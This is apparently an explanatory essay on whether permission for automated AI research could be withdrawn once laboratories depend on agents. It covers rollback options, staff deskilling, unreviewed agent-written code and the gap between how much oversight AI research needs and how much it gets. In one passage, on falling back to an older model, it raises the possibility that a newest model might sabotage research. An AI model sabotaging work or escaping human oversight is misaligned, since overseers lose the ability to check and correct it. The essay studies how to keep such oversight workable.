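# Whether permission for automated AI research can be withdrawn once laboratories depend on it

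## What an authorization covers and what ending it would require

Companies that develop artificial intelligence now use their own AI agents for part of the work. An agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task of many steps by itself, such as writing code, running it, reading the error message and trying again. Automated AI research is research and engineering that agents do on new AI systems, with or without a person directing them. Several proposals would require an authorization for this research, a permission that a company's governing body or a government grants for specified kinds of research and a specified period. Once a laboratory has arranged its staff and plans around its agents, whether the authority could in practice decline to renew the authorization depends first on what the agents do there and what would have to stop.

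### One task, from request to merged code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a typical case. Tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash after a routine software upgrade at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, changing one environment setting at a time, and found that a single obscure debugging flag triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The work took Claude about two hours and would normally have taken a person two or three days.

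A code change still has to be merged into the codebase that the whole company builds on. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer first checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws. Engineers direct and review the work but type little of the code, and their review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown. One family of models may therefore diagnose a fault, write the repair and check it, with one person involved at the start and another near the end.

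Repairs are the easier part of research to hand over to AI agents. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, distinguishes a research engineer's tasks (coding an experiment, making sure it doesn't crash, collecting data) from a research scientist's (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, deciding which ideas get computing power). At the time of the workshop, agents were most useful for the engineering. By April 2026, Anthropic had given Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and the agents designed every experiment themselves. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and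 the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

### A permission that expires

An authorization would have to set its limits somewhere in this range. It might let agents write and run code but not choose experiments, or let them experiment only on small models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a workable list of activities. It sorts the company's use of agents with a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides the work into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

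Under this kind of authorization, the listed uses are prohibited by default and the permission has an end date. The laboratory must therefore apply and make its case, and the permission ends if nobody acts. Under an ordinary rule, an authority that wants to stop something must build a case and win the argument.

The idea that AI self-improvement should require human consent predates the present level of automation. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing at the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on several red lines. One of them rules out AI systems that can copy or improve themselves unless people have expressly approved this and helped with it. The wording does not specify how long an approval lasts or who could withdraw it.

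An authorization ends if its term runs out without renewal, if the authority refuses the laboratory's application to renew it, or if the authority revokes it before the term is over. In practice, these differ mostly in how much warning the laboratory gets. It knows the date of a possible lapse from the first day. A refusal leaves it the rest of the term to prepare, and a revocation may leave it none.

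No general licensing regime for automated AI research appears to be in force anywhere as of December 2026. Even disclosure is largely voluntary. Toner and colleagues noted in January that the transparency laws enacted by then did not focus on indicators of automation in AI research. In September OpenAI argued that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build their own successors), and it promised to keep reporting without such a requirement. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist called at the same time for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown.

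The closest existing thing to an authorization is a company's own safety framework, a published policy that requires safeguards or a halt once a model reaches a stated level of capability. Unlike an authorization, a framework lets work continue until someone finds that a model has crossed a threshold, and the company itself weighs the evidence. That evidence can be weak. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator of AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse. An authority using such a report to decide whether to renew an authorization would have poor grounds for either granting or refusing it.

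Governments have also issued orders against particular models. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Such orders apply to the models they name and do not set terms for automated research in general.

### How far back a laboratory would go

When an authorization ends, the laboratory has to return to a less automated way of working. The extent of this rollback can vary a great deal.

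The smallest rollback keeps the same agents under tighter limits. The laboratory might cut off their access to the training cluster, cap the number that run at once, or require a person's approval before each experiment. Unattended work would stop, but agents would go on writing code, and research would slow by however long people took to approve things. Much of what this requires already exists. Anthropic screens every action its agents take before they carry it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report. Making the screening stricter would involve changing settings more than reorganising the laboratory, though people would have to handle whatever was held back.

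A deeper rollback withdraws the newest model and lets the laboratory continue with an older fallback model that the authority has approved. OpenAI's teams did roughly this in August 2026, when new security restrictions on the company's Astra model led them to shift computing power to other models. The same workflows continue but fail more often, and how much more often depends on the age of the fallback model. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Anthropic found that Claude's success rate, as judged by a Claude model, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Going back six months would have cut that rate to about one in four. The loss is larger on a test of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours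 to reach fourfold.

Falling back to an older model addresses only some of the reasons an authority might have for refusing permission. An older, better-tested model helps if the authority is worried that the newest one might sabotage the research, but not if it is worried that nobody at the laboratory understands the research any longer, because an AI agent would still be doing the same job.

If permission is withdrawn completely, the laboratory works without agents, and people write the code, start the experiments, watch the training runs and look for bugs. The laboratory also loses its automated reviewer, so human reviewers, who were already the bottleneck, have to take on its share of the checking. The company can still sell its existing models because the permission covers only research, and a training run already under way can continue if enough people know how to look after it.

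However, "without agents" does not exclude every model that laboratories depend on. Toner and colleagues describe how laboratories use language models as judges, at massive scale, to filter training data, grade solutions and assist in safety training. A model that only grades an answer is not an agent in the sense used here, because it does not carry out a task of many steps. Yet a laboratory that lost its graders might be unable to train any model in the usual way. An authority that orders a full rollback therefore has to decide whether laboratories may keep their graders, and that decision could matter more than how the order treats coding agents.

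No rollback, at any depth, undoes what the agents have already contributed. A model they helped to train keeps its abilities after the permission ends. The authority could order the company to shelve that model, but this would be a separate decision about a product of the research. Findings are harder to take back, because staff know them. The engineer who has learned which debugging flag crashes the training jobs can avoid it without Claude. The same holds for more important discoveries. OpenAI staff credited Codex, the company's coding agent, with helping to generate key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and researchers who understand those insights can go on applying them by hand. Ending an authorization therefore limits only future gains, and if the authority waits for an alarming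 result before it refuses permission, the laboratory will already have that result.

### Automation and dependence

A statute, a contract or a company's charter can settle who may end a permission, but whether the laboratory can function without it depends on people, code and commitments. A board with an undisputed right to refuse may therefore find that it cannot do so in practice. In a small example from OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments were failing. Attendance declined as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. That team is free to restart them, but its members have moved on to other work.

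A laboratory depends on its agents to the extent that its work would slow or fail if it lost them. The published figures on automation do not measure this dependence, though they are easily mistaken for measures of it.

The best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company counts lines that reach production and that it can trace to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the tracing is incomplete and the remainder includes auto-generated code that no person typed. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude's share of code contributions in September was over 90%. Company leaders had earlier used "90% or more" for a looser count that included scripts and experimental code, so the May and September figures may not be comparable.

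Neither shows what would happen without Claude. Some of the code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. A laboratory that lost the capacity for such clean-up would be worse off, but its main research would continue. Losing a few hundred lines that keep a large training run going would be more serious, even though so few lines barely affect a percentage of all code.

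Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, measures research work instead of lines of code. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. The Rundown AI explains that Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The Rundown AI puts the figure at under 1% in February, and KSL puts it at 1% in March. Claude also collaborated on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it. The 90% figure may be the better indicator of dependence, because a person can nominally lead a task that they could no longer finish alone. But it doesn't separate slight help from indispensable help, and the 26% might include tasks that an engineer could take back without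 much trouble.

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These rates cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, and since that mix changed over the year, some of the rise may come from better choices about what to delegate. A success rate of 46% also doesn't show how much a laboratory depends on its agents.

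Surveys in which staff imagine working without the agents come closer to measuring dependence. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. At face value, a full rollback would cut their output on existing projects by three quarters. Anthropic suspects the true effect was somewhat smaller, since developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In a separate survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked what payment people would hypothetically accept to give up their AI tools, and tried to distinguish the value the tools add from mere speed. In OpenAI's blunter version, the median of 101 respondents would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This is the closest estimate yet of how much teams would give up for access, but the trade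 was hypothetical, and a company that really made it would have fewer people to fall back on when the three months ended.

Better evidence would come from records that a laboratory could keep routinely. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track, among other things, how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time, what share of research spending goes to capital, and which permissions their AI systems hold. The paper's main concern is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets, where oversight means both understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Automation can narrow the gap, because agents leave extensive logs and free people to check results. It can also widen the gap, because agents produce more for people to review, companies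 may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code that they need to catch errors. A comprehension audit, an oral examination without AI help, would be meant to reveal that loss. A rollback depends on the same people and knowledge, since the staff best placed to tell an authority that a permission should end are largely the ones who would have to do the work afterwards.

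## Loss of staff and of the skill to work without agents

To work without agents, a laboratory needs staff who can do the research themselves. It can run short of them by cutting posts or leaving them unfilled, by letting its experts fall out of practice, or by hiring juniors who never learn to do the tasks that agents already handled when they joined. Only the cuts would show in a headcount, so a laboratory can lose the skill even while it is hiring rapidly.

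### Staff numbers have grown so far

The leading laboratories show little sign yet of replacing researchers with agents. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to figures from its October securities filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Claude took over most of the company's coding in almost the same period. Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, nearly six times as much as a year earlier, and linked the increase to headcount growth.

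OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, with research among the areas that would get most of the new posts. Reuters (2026) reported those figures in March, citing a Financial Times article based on two unnamed sources, but could not verify them. In August the company was still advertising 749 jobs, according to *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page on the job-board tracker FirstIn. Some of the research posts listed had been open for two or three years, including some in alignment and safety training. Perhaps no suitable candidate wanted them, but companies also leave standing advertisements up, so the list is poor evidence that posts are going unfilled.

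These totals include sales and support staff, so a laboratory could shrink one research group without visibly changing them. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, some of them in FAIR, its long-established research group. In the memo announcing the cuts, Meta argued that smaller teams would make decisions faster, and it went on hiring for the newer group that builds its most advanced models. The cuts look more like a reorganisation than a replacement of people by agents.

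Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year because sales grew even faster than the workforce. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) places it just behind Nvidia's in a comparison of ten large US media and technology firms. The increase is not evidence that staff were replaced, and the ratio doesn't measure how many people do research.

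Jobs that a company never created may matter more to a rollback than jobs it cut. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. An hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time, so the company would not necessarily need four times the staff to carry on without agents. But experiments per active experimenter also reached a record that month, partly because OpenAI had more computing power. A team that plans its work around that volume will be short of people when the agents stop, even if it has never dismissed anyone.

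Spending on agents could widen the shortfall. The Information reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said at a conference in July that researchers would soon spend as much on Codex as the company spends on hiring researchers. A manager who pays for agents and staff out of one budget has a reason to buy more agent time instead of creating a new position.

A company can cut posts in a day, but refilling them takes longer. Anthropic added about 200 people a month, net of departures, for 21 months, which suggests that a rich laboratory can recruit quickly. Former employees would be the fastest to bring back because they already know the systems. Success in recruiting new staff or rehiring old staff would depend on who else was hiring. If an authority refused permission to a single laboratory, its former staff might prefer rivals that still had agents, and some of its present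 staff might join them. If the authority refused every laboratory at once, they would all compete for the same people.

Rapid growth also leaves a laboratory with few people who remember working without agents. Fewer than one in five of Anthropic's current employees can have been there before 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Most of the others, even if they are excellent programmers, have never seen Anthropic's research done without agents.

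### Experts who stop practising

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control of industrial plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why experts who stay in their jobs may still be unable to take over the work from a machine. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which the operator loses without practice. Machines also tend to fail in unusual conditions, so the person who takes over needs more skill than the job used to require. Bainbridge noticed that the first operators of automated plants relied on what they had learned by running the plants by hand, experience that the next generation would not have.

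Senior researchers at today's laboratories are in the position of those first operators. A lapse or a refusal would be easier to handle than the emergencies Bainbridge had in mind, because staff would have some warning and would not need to act within seconds. A revocation would be closer to those emergencies, because an authority would be most likely to revoke a permission after agents had done something alarming. Staff would then have to take over the work while finding out what had gone wrong.

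The evidence that laboratory staff have stopped practising their skills is mostly testimony. One employee quoted by Anthropic had last written code about five months earlier. Another described days when everything breaks, the cause is a mystery, and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are individual remarks from internal discussions, as of May 2026, and Anthropic chose which to publish. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told MIT Technology Review that nobody edits code all the time any more and that the job is now to manage a group of Codex agents. Pachocki typed everything by hand until recently, refusing even autocomplete, and still would not hand complex decisions about a system's architecture to an agent.

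Reviewing what agents produce may not keep a laboratory's engineers in practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this work wears down the abilities it requires. Agents ask for approval so often that people stop looking closely at what they approve. Agents also produce material faster than anyone can read it, so reviewers take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over time they lose track of the state of the system and struggle to find and fix even simple faults.

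Mitchell and colleagues argue for better-designed oversight, relying on other people's studies, several of which are self-reports or early results. They do not measure researchers at a frontier laboratory. Still, their argument weakens the assumption that people who review agents' work keep the skill to work without them. A person can approve hundreds of code changes without having to work out where to start, which they would need to do if the agents were withdrawn.

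The best-known measurement of experts losing skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to point out suspected growths during bowel examinations. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after, when the doctors were using the tool for some patients and not for others. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before the tool arrived and 22.4% of the 648 after.

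If lost skill caused the fall, experienced specialists lost about a fifth of their detections in three months. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and other things changed between the two periods. The centres carried out far more examinations in the later period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. They may also have become used to waiting for the tool to mark the screen, a habit that could fade soon after the tool is removed. The study did not follow the doctors after a permanent withdrawal, so it gives no recovery time. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also very different from debugging a training run. The result makes rapid deskilling among experts plausible but does not establish it, and nobody appears to have published a similar before-and-after test of AI researchers.

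### Juniors who never acquire the skill

Juniors who start work among agents may never have learned to work without them, whereas experts who lose that skill can at least hope to recover it. Anthropic says its staff usually start with small tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken button, then move on to goals they work out how to reach, and finally decide which problems deserve attention. Agents are now very good at the small tasks, so juniors can skip them, but people used to learn how the systems behave by doing those tasks.

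In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this kind of learning in a randomised experiment. They asked 52 software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that was new to all of them. One group had a chat assistant, while the other had web search and the documentation. Everyone then took a quiz on the library that included debugging and reading code. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average.

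InfoQ (2026) reports that participants who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it generate the code scored below 40%. However, participants chose their own approach, and those who were struggling may have been more inclined to delegate. InfoQ calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for seven years or longer, so the result may apply to anyone who has to learn an unfamiliar tool. The experiment measured how much people learned in a single session with a chatbot. It cannot show how fast an existing skill fades or whether a few weeks of ordinary work would have closed the gap.

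Results from other experiments are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 review, describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved performance at the time but harmed it afterwards, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students with access to AI did better on a later test without it. A single study session raised the scores of students without AI by about one standard deviation, and access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter. Part of this benefit remained a week later. Excluding students who broke the test's rules reduces the estimated benefit, to 0.15 standard deviations under one method of identifying them.

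The results are less contradictory than they look, because people tend to learn more when they use AI to explain something than when they use it to do the task for them. Laboratories use agents to do tasks. A junior staff member who wants to learn therefore has to ask for explanations that the task does not require, probably while colleagues are waiting for the result.

A manager cannot judge a junior's unaided ability from work done with AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people did better with AI than when they had to continue alone. Once alone, those who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 puzzles correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Participants chose whether to ask, however, so weaker solvers may have been more likely to seek help.

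Frontier laboratories may avoid the worst of this loss of skill because they hire unusually strong people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025, and checked their practice records for signs that AI was doing the work for them. Users with stronger signs of this improved more slowly, but only if they did not appear on the rosters of two elite programming contests. This fits the idea that contests that ban AI select people who use it to practise better, though the records can't establish cause. A laboratory could similarly test applicants without AI, but the good programmers it hired would still have to learn its own systems, and they would be learning them alongside agents.

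This loss grows with each intake of junior staff and is the slowest to reverse. If the agents are withdrawn, juniors have to complete the training they missed when the seniors who could teach them are busiest. Hiring experienced people from elsewhere is faster, if other companies have kept training them.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Much of what juniors learn from seniors is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words and acquire by working alongside those who already have it. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs and decades of test data, but they described their work as a matter of judgement, including judgement about when to trust the programs. Newcomers learned this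 judgement over years from experienced colleagues.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from the history of the bomb that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented", and a later programme would have to rediscover some of what it needed. Spies had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb by 1945, but the first Soviet test came in 1949. Britain, whose scientists had worked on the American project, took more than five years from its January 1947 decision to build a bomb until its first test. The United States had taken about three years with no example to copy. Shortages of plutonium and uranium explain part of the Soviet and British delays, but the plans clearly did not make copying quick.

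In a smaller case, the US government had to recover lost knowledge of how to make a classified material, code-named Fogbank, that is used in some nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. When the government decided in 2000 to refurbish the warheads, it needed more, but the plant had kept few records of the process and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that these difficulties had delayed the refurbishment by at least a year and added about $69 million to its cost. Workers made the material again in 2008, about eight years after the programme began, although part of that time went on building a new facility.

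Engineers at Los Alamos later explained that one of the raw materials had once contained an impurity that the finished product needed, and that the modern process removed it. The old process had worked without anyone knowing the impurity's role, so nobody had recorded it and the original workers could not have taught it to anyone.

Keeping a large training run working depends on habits such as knowing which warnings to ignore and whom to ask about an odd result. Colleagues at AI laboratories used to pass these on while helping one another. An employee quoted by Anthropic recalls a "gift economy" of small favours, such as getting a script to run, and regards each request that now goes to Claude as a lost chance to work with a person. OpenAI has measured a decline in posts in one of its main channels for technical help, and as far as it knows the questions have not moved to another channel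 run by people. If agents now hold most of the answers, a rollback would remove those answers when staff had to start asking one another again.

Fogbank is a pessimistic guide to how long it would take to recover these skills. The plant had been idle for over a decade and its staff had gone, while an AI laboratory that was refused permission would still employ the people who used the agents the day before. Agents also leave logs, which record far more than the plant's technicians did. A failed software experiment may take only an afternoon, so staff can rediscover forgotten tricks by trial and error, except in the largest training runs, which are too expensive to repeat. Months seem a more reasonable guess than years for a laboratory that has kept its experienced staff. If they had left too, a timescale like Fogbank's would be more plausible. Code that nobody has ever read poses a separate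 problem, because staff would have to learn how it works for the first time.

### What would come back, and how soon

An optimistic but sensible guess is that senior staff in 2026 would regain their fluency within weeks. They have decades of practice behind them and at most a year or two of interruption, and research on memory has found since the nineteenth century that people relearn things faster than they first learned them. This argument gets weaker every year and offers little reassurance about junior staff. No published experiment seems to have timed how quickly a software engineer returns to full speed after a long period of delegating to agents.

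Aviation provides the closest test of which skills survive automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

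That result bears on the common reassurance that AI researchers may lose coding fluency but will keep their judgement about what to study. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects researchers to spend more time on hypotheses and ideas and less on running experiments, according to The Information. If so, they would get more practice at judgement. Laboratory records partly support this. High-level planning is still a minimal part of what agents produce at OpenAI, and in the six months to July more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so people there still make decisions and correct agents every day.

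Anthropic has compared researchers' and models' decisions about what to do next in an investigation. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done instead. A Claude model that could see how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. For 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So human judgement was still valuable, at least this spring. But these researchers had learned their trade before agents did most of the work, so the test cannot show whether someone who has only directed agents would choose as well.

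The pilots' results suggest that the popular reassurance may be backwards. Typing code resembles the manual control that came back easily. Working out why a run failed without an agent's help is more like navigating without the map, and a researcher needs that skill both to repair the run and to judge whether its result means anything. Sixteen pilots are too few to settle the matter, and an engineer's work differs from theirs. Still, the pilots who had kept their minds on the flight lost less skill, which gives a laboratory some control over the outcome. Researchers who follow an agent's reasoning and try to predict its next result are probably keeping more of the skill than those who read only its final summary. A laboratory could find out who has kept it by having researchers work without agents for a few weeks, well before an authority makes them do so.

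## Code and experiments that no person has read

Researchers who have kept their skills may still be unable to take over a system if nobody has ever read its code. Programmers have always had to work on code written by people who had left, but those people understood it and often left comments, a design document or a colleague who remembered their reasons. When agents write, test and approve code themselves, there may be nobody to ask why it was written that way.

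### How unread code builds up

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives a fictional example of a team that no longer fully understands its own software. The team's program tries many ways of fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose), scores each resulting model and sends the best one to a queue that other teams use. Agents wrote about 70% of the program in six weeks. A person reviewed every change and the tests passed, but the volume of changes tripled and reviewers made fewer comments per line. When an auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early, the team lead answers that the program leaves it out of the ranking. In fact, the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run can win, and nobody on the team knows whether one has.

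This team could still take over from its agents, because it understands the design and one member finds the relevant code during the meeting. Without agents, the team would work more slowly and run into more surprises like this one.

As people fall further behind, agents take over the reviewing too. The person who requested a change may then read only the agent's summary of it, and no one else learns how the program works. An experienced engineer can still read the code, but has to learn the whole program before repairing it. Learning one program might take days, and a laboratory has many of them.

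Documentation changes next, because people explain their design choices mainly for colleagues and have less reason to do so when the next reader will be an agent. Agents also keep notes. Armin Ronacher, who created the Flask web framework, let a group of them work unsupervised for a weekend and gave them a folder for their records. Such notes may be readable and more thorough than most programmers' notes, but if people never use them, nobody notices when they stop matching the code. An engineer who finds the median rule in the scoring program then can't tell whether it is a mistake or a deliberate choice that something else relies on.

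Once a laboratory depends on code and experiments that no person has read, a human team probably could not take over within the notice an authority is likely to give. The team could repair a crash, because engineers can see when a program crashes and when it stops crashing, but it would struggle with a program that runs normally and produces plausible wrong numbers, because nobody could establish what the right numbers were meant to be.

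Other work then starts to depend on the unread program. Teams train on models from its queue, agents write tools that rely on the format of its output, and researchers draw conclusions from its rankings. A team may be able to keep the program running, but removing it would break tools that nobody has listed, and correcting its scores would cast doubt on later results.

When programmers remove code, they normally run automated tests and assume the removal was safe if the tests still pass. Merz (2026), in *AI usage generates a fragile codebase*, complains that AI agents write many tests of trivial functions and few of the things users care about, which leaves gaps that the usual coverage figures don't reveal. This is one engineer's opinion, but if it is right, the tests could pass after an unsafe removal.

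A laboratory ordered to stop using agents could keep the code they had written, freeze it and work around it. Frozen code works until something around it changes. A routine upgrade crashed Anthropic's training jobs, and without Claude somebody would have had to trace the fault through code they might never have seen.

### Measurements of human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest record of review passing from people to agents. It covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they merged each month. Monthly output per active developer rose from about 21 changes to 44. Total volume tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much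 to check.

The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person other than the author fell from 89% to 68%, while the share checked by an AI reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer wrote comments as often as before but approved about twice as many changes without comment.

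The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against the fear that code starts failing as soon as people stop reading it closely. It is much weaker evidence about whether laboratories could stop using AI. Developers usually undo a change because they notice a problem soon after merging it, and the figures can't show whether anyone could modify the code a year later without AI. He and his colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not capture maintainability.

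They also found that adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories they estimated a 12% increase, which was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Unread code may therefore be accumulating mainly in the newest systems, while people still know the old ones fairly well. An AI laboratory that keeps rebuilding its training software would have fewer old systems to rely on.

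Bodkin and colleagues studied review in open-source AI projects, using merged changes from 2,135 public repositories owned by 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months to June 2026. They searched for traces of AI, such as the signature that Claude Code adds to its work, and counted the comments people left on specific lines within eight weeks of each change's submission. Their main figures exclude 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a quarter.

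In early 2024, reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines in the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, they left 1.44 on changes with traces of AI and 1.82 on other changes. About 17% of changes had such traces by then, but some AI tools leave none, so the other changes must also include AI-written code.

It is easy to read too much into these figures, because the changes also grew. The paper's totals imply that the average reviewed change without traces of AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, counting generated and copied files. Comments per change fell by only about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.10.

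The share of changes that got any human review stayed near 80% for contributors without traces of AI. For changes with such traces, it was 71% in June 2026, though weighting projects by their number of regular contributors instead of their volume of changes removes the gap. For the 42 high-volume accounts, the share fell from about half to 20%. It was still 44% for these accounts in projects active throughout the study, so most of the drop seems to come from newer projects entering the sample.

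Both studies measure reviewing, which is a proxy for understanding. A reviewer can read code carefully and have nothing to add, and people may study their agents' code before they submit it. Neither study covers the private code of a frontier laboratory, where agents do more of the work and mistakes have larger consequences.

### What laboratory staff report

No frontier laboratory appears to have published figures on how much of its code people still read, so the evidence from inside them comes from researchers' own accounts. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. In a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, Selsam adds, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam was writing to raise the alarm about AI, but says that although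 models have made coding much faster, designing experiments, interpreting ambiguous results and deciding what to scale up still slow research down.

According to Bodkin and colleagues, another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the pseudonym roon, wrote that the company's staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of its Astra model to read what another has produced. Roon thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI developer predicts programmers will soon "declare bankruptcy"* reports an earlier prediction by roon that developers would openly admit to not understanding the code they submit. Roon expected this to cause failures that are harder to debug than usual but that someone eventually fixes. If agents do the fixing, these failures might not get fixed after a rollback.

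Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a list of stages of AI adoption in July 2026 and placed Anthropic "on step 3 and pushing toward 4". As Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, development at step 3 runs automatically, and people step in only when something unusual happens. The safeguards are automatic reviews and control over the agents' inputs. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and people set the overall intent for hundreds or thousands of them. Neither step requires documentation that a person could understand.

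Cherny was describing where work was heading, and he has an interest in promoting the tool that makes it possible. In August, Anthropic still classed none of its research and development as fully autonomous, so step 4 was probably some way off for research. Selsam and roon have less reason to exaggerate, since admitting that they don't read their code reflects badly on them. Still, these are three people at two companies, and none estimates how much of the code nobody has read. Their accounts make it likely that both laboratories have unread code, but do not show whether it is used for a minor tool or a main training run.

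### Results that nobody has checked

Agents can also produce research results faster than people can read them. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field and told them to keep making progress. They supplied no scientific ideas and had a fresh agent review every result. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major error in the part they had checked, so they can't dismiss the rest as worthless.

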